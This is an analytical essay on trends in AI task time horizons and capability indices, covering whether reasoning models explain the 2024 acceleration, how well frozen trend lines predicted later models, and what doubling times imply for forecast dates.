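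Data from ordinary work suggest slower growth. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results using the capability index. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the doubling time, but Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. Four months is a short period, and the earlier record-setters show that a few months of data can mislead, but this is one of the few attempts to measure a trend on real work.

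### How independent the measures are

The three measures with a speed-up in 2024 overlap heavily, so they are not three separate confirmations. From GPT-4 to November 2025, thirteen models set records on METR's original tasks and thirteen set records on the capability index. Six models did both: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o3 and GPT-5. The measures also share benchmarks such as FrontierMath, which contributes to both the mathematics index and the capability index.

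GPT-4 may be the main reason that growth appears to speed up in early 2024, both in METR's time horizons and in Epoch AI's capability index. In the index scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-4 is at 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus is at 126.5 almost a year later. The index therefore has the same flat stretch as METR's horizons, followed by the same rapid growth. Both series would bend upwards in early 2024 if OpenAI produced an unusually strong model for its date and other developers needed a year to catch up. Using a different set of questions would not remove the bend, because GPT-4 would be ahead of its time on those as well.

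This is a real event, not a measurement error, so the shared flat stretch is evidence that frontier progress slowed and then recovered. But because the measures share that stretch, they do not independently confirm that the underlying rate changed permanently.

Scores on different benchmarks may also be distorted in the same way. Benchmark developers often write new tests to challenge current models, and companies then train on similar problems. If that cycle sped up in 2024, scores on many benchmarks could accelerate together without a matching change in usefulness elsewhere. Ho and colleagues found a correlation between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85. This suggests that the two measures track the same thing, but it also means that the second adds less new information than an independent measure would.

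The other measures help rule out explanations specific to METR. Neither errors in the human task times nor the gap between SWAA and HCAST can cause a bend in the trend of an index that contains no task times. The other measures are much less helpful for ruling out explanations that involve the models themselves or what companies trained them to do.

### Whether reasoning models came too late

The main objection to reasoning models as the cause is that the estimated breaks mostly come before the first such model. Fitted breaks in METR's horizons mostly fall between March and May 2024, and the break in the capability index falls in April 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break in the index runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before that release.

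This objection is weaker than it looks because the two segments of a hinged line have to meet, so the line cannot jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden improvement and also progressed faster afterwards, the line would have to steepen before their release to reach them.

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning models and record-setting ordinary models, using scores available on 1 September 2026. The reasoning line rises by 14.2 points a year and the ordinary line by 6.4. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points higher. The gap grows by 7.8 points a year, so if both lines are extended backwards, they cross roughly 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024.

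If those two lines were exactly right, a hinged line would probably bend between February and September, even though nothing changed before September. April is well within that range. Resampling does not fix this, since each new data set contains the same jump. On METR's TH1 horizons, the jump at o1-preview is smaller, and the two lines cross in mid-June, about three months before the model's release.

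The break date therefore does not rule out reasoning models as the cause of the speedup. A better test is whether ordinary models sped up on their own, and the result depends heavily on GPT-4. Epoch AI's trend line for ordinary models includes ten models, but GPT-4 accounts for 58% of the total squared deviation of their release dates from the mean. The table shows how the slope changes when GPT-4 is excluded.

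| Record-setting models included | Number | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (Mar 2023 – Feb 2025) | 10 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary, Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 (Feb 2024 – Feb 2025) | 9 | 10.8 |
| Ordinary, Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Feb – Jun 2024) | 4 | 11.5 |
| Reasoning, o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 (Sep 2024 – Jun 2026) | 13 | 14.2 |

Reasoning models improved 2.2 times as fast as ordinary models when GPT-4 is included, but only 1.3 times as fast when it is excluded. Most of the difference in speed between the two types comes from the year after GPT-4, when task horizons were flat and there were no reasoning models to compare.

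Leaving GPT-4 out may not be the right choice, because the line then starts at a low point, as a fit to METR's horizons does when it begins with GPT-4o. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If the score were at the bottom of that range, the slope for the ten ordinary models would be 8.8 points a year, between the two estimates, and 2023 would be less flat than it appears.

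METR's horizons show the same early growth. The record horizon doubled about every 96 days from GPT-4o in May 2024 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, and o1-preview was the only reasoning model to set a record in that period. That is faster than the trend line through reasoning models up to Claude Opus 4.5, which has a doubling time of 137 days. The October Sonnet did not use long written reasoning, but its horizon was 29.6 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, which came out only six weeks earlier.

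Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, too late to explain the rapid progress between February and June, but they are a good candidate for why the fast growth lasted. Once o1-mini came out, non-reasoning models stopped setting overall records on the capability index. By the end of February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the line for non-reasoning models was 8.3 points below the line for reasoning models, or about seven months of progress at the reasoning models' rate.

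Ordinary models kept improving after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI counts every model released after it as a reasoning model for simplicity, but Moonshot's original Kimi K2, from July 2025, did not write out long reasoning. It scored 140.6, three points above GPT-4.5 but below the 142.7 that o1 scored in December 2024. Adding K2 to the ten ordinary models raises their slope only from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year.

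Companies moved much of their effort to reasoning models once these worked, so ordinary models probably received less attention. The slower progress of ordinary models after 2024 is therefore an unreliable estimate of what would have happened without reasoning models. Most likely, ordinary models recovered quickly from a slow year in 2023, and reasoning models then kept growth fast when it might have slowed again.

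### What else changed in 2024

"Reasoning" is also a label for several changes. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, companies began to use more computation for each answer, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning late in training, and released models that wrote out their reasoning. Any of these changes could have contributed, as could better training data.

Developers can use reinforcement learning without producing a model that visibly reasons at length. For example, a model can write a program, run automatic tests on it, and learn from whether it passed. If Anthropic or OpenAI started training models this way at scale in early 2024, that would explain why models improved at software tasks before o1-preview.

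Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best evidence for this. It had twice the horizon of GPT-4o and was so good at software engineering that people suspected at the time that it had been trained with reinforcement learning. The capability index, which covers much more than software, puts o1-preview (135.8) ahead of the October version of Sonnet (134.3), the reverse of their order by horizon. Sonnet being unusually strong at programming would explain the difference. Ho and colleagues also found that some later Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. They regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code.

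But Anthropic has not published enough about how it trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to settle the matter. Reinforcement learning on code could explain the model's good performance on code, but so could more or better code in the ordinary training data.

**Better data.** Developers had been putting more work into selecting and writing training material since at least 2023, and they had strong reasons to favour software engineering. Better data fits the early date of the speed-up and requires no new type of model. But it fits a gradual improvement better than a sudden one, and does not by itself explain why reasoning models pulled so far ahead. Better data probably helped in every period, so this explanation needs evidence that data improved faster in 2024 than before, and there seems to be no public measurement of that.

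**More computation per answer.** A reasoning model can spend many thousands of words working on a problem before it answers, but this extra computation alone probably doesn't explain much of its advantage in METR's tests. METR gave the models in its original study enough computation that more would not have improved their results, so older models could already keep working but made poor use of the extra computation. Reasoning models are better at turning it into progress, an ability that companies developed mainly through reinforcement learning.

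WeirdML V2, which limits submissions and tools, shows no acceleration, though one would expect at least some if long reasoning by itself raised performance on everything. The lack of acceleration also hints that gains depend on whether companies trained for similar work, but only weakly, because there is so little early data.

Training models on human ratings of their answers cannot explain a break in 2024, because OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT in January 2022.

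How long the faster rate should last depends on which of these explanations is correct. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the speed-up to growth in the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of all training computation. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training computation on reinforcement learning, then increases that amount tenfold a year while the total triples. The share reaches 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. It would pass 100% during the fourth year, so growth in reinforcement learning computation has to slow to the growth rate of the total before then.

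That argument is sound about spending but less certain about results, since companies could also learn to use each unit of computation better.

### A further speed-up at Anthropic

There is also some evidence of a second acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Since the comparison period begins in March 2024, this acceleration would be in addition to the earlier one.

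Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

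The choice of models also matters. METR's analysis includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out. They may well, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

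The size of the recent speedup in Epoch AI's record-setting scores for public models, the latest of which is from June 2026, depends on the comparison period. Records on its index rose by about 16.5 points a year from April 2024 to October 2025 and about 18.3 points a year after that, or 1.1 times as fast. But the earlier period includes the jump in scores that came with the first reasoning models. If that period starts with o1-mini instead, its rate is 12.7 points a year, and the later rate is about 1.4 times as fast. Epoch AI describes the growth since September 2024 as linear.

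METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. This cause would differ from those proposed for 2024, and it could strengthen as models improve. If time horizons had sped up as much as Anthropic's index, a four-month doubling time would now be close to two months. METR's 3.6-month estimate covers a longer period and might not show such a recent change, so treating even the faster rate as constant is risky.

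## What each rate predicted, and what it implies for forecast dates

The fairest test of a trend line is how well it predicts models released after it was fitted. Every fit so far has depended on a start date or break date that people chose after seeing the results. If both fits stop at o3, released in April 2025, no later model can influence either line or the choice of its start date.

### Both trends frozen at April 2025

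The full-range trend predicts a horizon of 78 minutes for GPT-5 and the recent trend predicts 172 minutes, while METR measured 137. The full-range trend, through the twelve record-setting models, passes through 6.3 minutes in mid-July 2023, 2.06 years before GPT-5 came out, and rises by 1.76 doublings a year. The recent trend, through the seven models from GPT-4o to o3, passes through 30 minutes in late October 2024, 0.78 years before GPT-5 came out, and rises by 3.19 doublings a year.

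Each prediction needs a margin of error. New models scatter around a line even when the line is right, and the line itself gets less certain further from its centre. In doublings, the 95% range for a new model extends either side of the prediction by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

Here x₀ is the new model's release date, s is the typical scatter around the line (0.56 doublings for the full-range trend and 0.25 for the recent one), and t allows for the small number of models (2.23 and 2.57, respectively). For Claude Opus 4.5, the range is a factor of 2.6 either way on the full-range trend and 2.1 on the recent one.

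The table compares the two frozen lines with METR's measurements, in hours. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is the largest in the data Malo and colleagues used, and it exceeds 16 hours, the point at which METR stops trusting its tasks.

| Model | Release | Full-range trend | Recent trend | Measured | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 1.2 (0.5–3.0) | 2.4 (1.3–4.4) | 1.8 | TH1 |
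| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 1.3 (0.5–3.3) | 2.9 (1.5–5.4) | 2.3 | TH1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 1.8 (0.7–4.8) | 5.4 (2.6–11) | 2.7 | TH1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 1.9 (0.7–4.9) | 5.6 (2.6–12) | 4.8 | TH1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 2.4 (0.9–6.3) | 8.6 (3.8–20) | 12.0 | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 2.9 (1.1–7.7) | 12.5 (5.1–31) | 17.4 | TH1.1 |

All four models measured on the original tasks landed between the two trend lines. The full-range trend was too low by a factor of 1.8 on average, and the recent trend was too high by a factor of 1.4. Neither trend clearly failed, though Opus 4.5 was only just inside the full-range trend's margin of error and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only just inside the recent trend's.

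The difference between the two trends' predictions is much clearer for the two models from 2026. Both models had horizons five or six times as long as the full-range trend predicted, well outside its margin of error. Their horizons were about 40% longer than the recent trend predicted, well within its margin.

METR had changed its tasks by then, so those two rows compare TH1.1 horizons with lines fitted to TH1. Opus 4.5 was measured on both sets, and its horizon was slightly longer on the new one. Adjusting for that ratio lowers Opus 4.6 only to 11.6 hours and Mythos Preview only to 16.8. A conversion based on one model is rough, but the new tasks would have to lengthen horizons at this level about fivefold for the full-range trend to match the measurements.

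Measurement uncertainty matters more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, overlaps the top of the range predicted by the full-range trend. The interval for Opus 4.5 is similarly wide and includes both trends' predictions. The evidence against the full-range trend is that all six models were above it, but they were measured on mostly the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

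### The months when the slow line looked right

Comparing the trend lines only when a strong model comes out favors the faster trend, because it ignores the gaps between releases. Checking the longest measured horizon on a random day would often have led to a different conclusion. On 18 November 2025, for example, that horizon was still GPT-5's 2.3 hours, which was closer to the full-range trend's 1.8 hours than to the recent trend's 5.4 hours.

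On a logarithmic scale, the full-range trend was closer than the recent trend on about 100 of the 222 days between the releases of o3 and Opus 4.5, mostly from mid-September onwards. This comparison is a little unfair to the recent trend, since both lines describe models on their release dates. Even so, the recent trend wasn't clearly closer until the last week of November.

A slightly slower version of the recent trend would have predicted the 2025 results better. If the line through the centre of the seven models had the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues published, instead of 114 days, it would have predicted 2.0 hours for GPT-5, 3.4 for Opus 4.5 and 4.9 for Opus 4.6. Its predictions for the four TH1 models are off by an average factor of only 1.2, but they are well below the results for the two 2026 models. A doubling time between four and five months fits the 2025 results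 best, and only the 2026 results suggest a shorter one.

Malo and colleagues ran a similar test with an earlier cut-off. They fitted a trend to frontier models released before the first preview of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in late February 2025. All eight later frontier models had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. They note that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have contributed to this gap. Their cut-off also leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the two models that would have steepened the trend most.

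There is only indirect evidence for models released after April 2026. According to Faisal's account of the November update, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, finishes tasks about a working week (40 hours) long. The frozen lines predict horizons of roughly 5 and 33 hours for September 2026. A description of what a model can finish is less precise than a 50% horizon, and these tasks were new, but 40 hours is still very hard to reconcile with 5.

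### What forecasters expected

Several people published forecasts that assumed different rates, and those who assumed a rate close to the old one predicted horizons that were too short. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt assumed a doubling time of 170 days, which put a two-week horizon (80 working hours) around the start of 2028. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate gives horizons of 3.6 hours for Opus 4.5 and 4.8 hours for Opus 4.6. The measured horizon was a third longer than this for Opus 4.5 and two and a half times as long for Opus 4.6.

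The doubling time he assumed also affected his longer-term forecasts. At 170 days per doubling, an 80% horizon of one month was about four years away, and he thought reaching it by the start of 2028 was unlikely. This was partly why he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. With a doubling time of four months, the same horizon would have been a little under three years away.

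The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made a much more aggressive forecast that was wrong in the other direction. On its curve, each doubling came faster than the last. According to a commenter replying to tdo in August 2025, the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the curve. That judgement has held up, since even the April 2026 model had an 80% horizon of only 3.1 hours, by Malo and colleagues' figures.

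Cotra made the most precise of these forecasts on 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. She reasoned that the long-run rate would bring the record to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent rate might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

Converting those figures into doubling times shows how cautious the adjustment was. Opus 4.5 was released 402 days before the end of 2026.

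| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time needed from Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 15 hours (Cotra's 20th percentile) | 8.3 months |
| 19 hours | 6.8 months (the full-range rate) |
| 24 hours (Cotra's median) | 5.8 months |
| 40 hours (Cotra's 80th percentile) | 4.4 months |
| 49 hours | 4.0 months |

A steady four-month doubling time would have taken the record time horizon past the forecaster's 80th percentile. She was in effect giving the recent trend less than a one-in-five chance of continuing all year, although METR would soon publish a second estimate of about four months. Her view was defensible in January because the TH1 data were still consistent with a one-off jump.

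Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later. Its time horizon of 12 hours covered 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings between 5 hours and 24. Even at the old rate, the remaining doubling would have brought the record to 24 hours by the end of August. In March, Cotra wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from 12 requires a doubling about every three and a half months, so within two months her forecast had moved from near the slow rate to the fast one.

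Cotra based her revision partly on one noisy estimate, the horizon of Opus 4.6. If the true horizon was at the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 had barely improved on Opus 4.5, and the January forecast was still on track. But she also relied on the long tasks and large software projects that agents had already completed.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the date on which the frontier reaches a target horizon is

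target date = starting date + D × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon)

where D is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. From the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 to a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to grow 13.9-fold, which is 3.8 doublings. That takes 26.6 months at seven months each, 15.2 months at four, and 13.7 months at 3.6.

The table measures time from the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and adds task horizons of a working week (40 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

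| Target | Doublings to go | 7 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 1.7 | Feb 2027 | Sep 2026 | Aug 2026 |
| Working month | 3.8 | Apr 2028 | May 2027 | Mar 2027 |
| Working year | 7.4 | May 2030 | Jul 2028 | Apr 2028 |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four moves the forecast date for a one-month task horizon almost a year earlier. Shortening it from four months to 3.6, the difference that received much of the attention in November 2026, moves the date six weeks earlier, which is too little to matter for most purposes.

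Starting a forecast from a single model is risky because any error in that model's measured horizon shifts the forecast date. With a four-month doubling time, starting from the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of its 12-hour estimate gives a one-month horizon anywhere from July 2026 to October 2027. It's usually better to start from the fitted line. On the recent trend of Malo and colleagues, which has a doubling time of 129 days, the frontier reaches one month around September 2027, with a 90% range from April 2027 to February 2028. Starting from Opus 4.6 at the same rate gives June 2027, about three months earlier, because their line was at about seven hours when Opus 4.6 came out.

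### METR's own forecast for one month

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target for two reasons. An AI that could do most things a knowledge worker does in a month would be able to write large applications and make scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so such an AI might be able to learn the background to a job as well as do isolated tasks.

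Their sensitivity analysis asked how far that date moves when the data or method change. They made 10,000 random changes of each kind and recalculated the date every time:

- They resampled the tasks, the models' runs and the models themselves, each separately.
- They varied the weighting of similar tasks and the strength of the regularisation penalty.
- They multiplied every task's human time by a random factor, drawn from the spread they had seen between people.

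The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The paper gives the late end of that range as mid-2031 in its introduction but mid-2030 in its discussion. Only mid-2030 fits a two-year range around mid-2029.

Kwa and colleagues then repeated the exercise with the 2024–2025 trend, which put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. This change moved the central date by more than the width of the first range. They said most of their uncertainty came from possible future changes in the trend and from whether results on METR's tasks carry over to real work, neither of which the analysis included.

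The frozen lines give almost the same dates. The full-range trend reaches 167 hours at the end of July 2029 and the recent trend in June 2027, about two years apart. Models released since the lines were frozen have brought the forecasts closer together. With data up to April 2026, Malo and colleagues get November 2028 from models since 2019 and September 2027 from models since 2023, 14 months apart.

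Most of that convergence came from the slow forecast, which moved eight months earlier, while the fast one moved about three months later. The new tasks and slightly different lists of models caused some of the movement. But new data should move a sound forecast either way by chance, while a line with too shallow a slope will keep giving earlier dates each time someone refits it.

### Why the slope usually matters more than the level

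If every measured horizon is too long by a factor of k, correcting the error adds log₂ k doublings before any target is reached. With a doubling time of D, every forecast date moves later by D × log₂ k, whether the target is a week-long task or a year-long one. An error in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling, so the resulting error in the forecast date grows with the number of doublings left.

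If all horizons are twice as long as they should be, correcting them adds one doubling, which makes each forecast date four months later on the recent trend and seven months later on the full-range trend. Using a doubling time of seven months when the true one is four makes the forecast too late by 5 months for a working week, 11 for a working month and 22 for a working year. The two errors are about the same size for a working week, but the error in doubling time is far larger for a working year.

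Kwa and colleagues could say that their broad conclusion would hold even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, because a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings. At their rate, that is just under two years, which is tolerable in a forecast that covers a decade. The same error is serious when the predicted event is about a year away. At four months per doubling, it adds 13 months, nearly doubling the wait for a one-month horizon.

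Errors in the estimated level of the time horizon deserve more attention than they did in 2025, because the frontier is now closer to the target. Starting from 12 hours with a four-month doubling time, the 2.3-fold error in horizons that ErnestScribbler considered shifts the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about five months, while a 10% error in the doubling time shifts it by about six weeks. The doubling time matters more than the level only when the candidate values are as far apart as four and seven months.

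Which horizon level to use sometimes depends on what the forecast is for. Malo and colleagues find that requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date when task horizons reach one month by 12 months on the recent trend, to September 2028, and by 21 months on the longer trend, to August 2030. A company that wants to replace staff who already know its code has to make a similar adjustment. At four months per doubling, the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and its own maintainers adds 9 to 17 months.

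The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant until the target. One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought each doubling might be easier than the last, but pointed out that training gets harder as tasks get longer. If a model is learning from tasks that take people eight months, a single attempt could take it more than two months, so it is hard to see how horizons could double every two months. The commenter thought it was unclear which effect is stronger.

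Some forecasters have stopped relying mainly on time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, from which they infer that the use of AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If they are right, the doubling time is already shrinking, and forecasts that assume a constant doubling time, including 3.6 months, will probably give dates that are too late.
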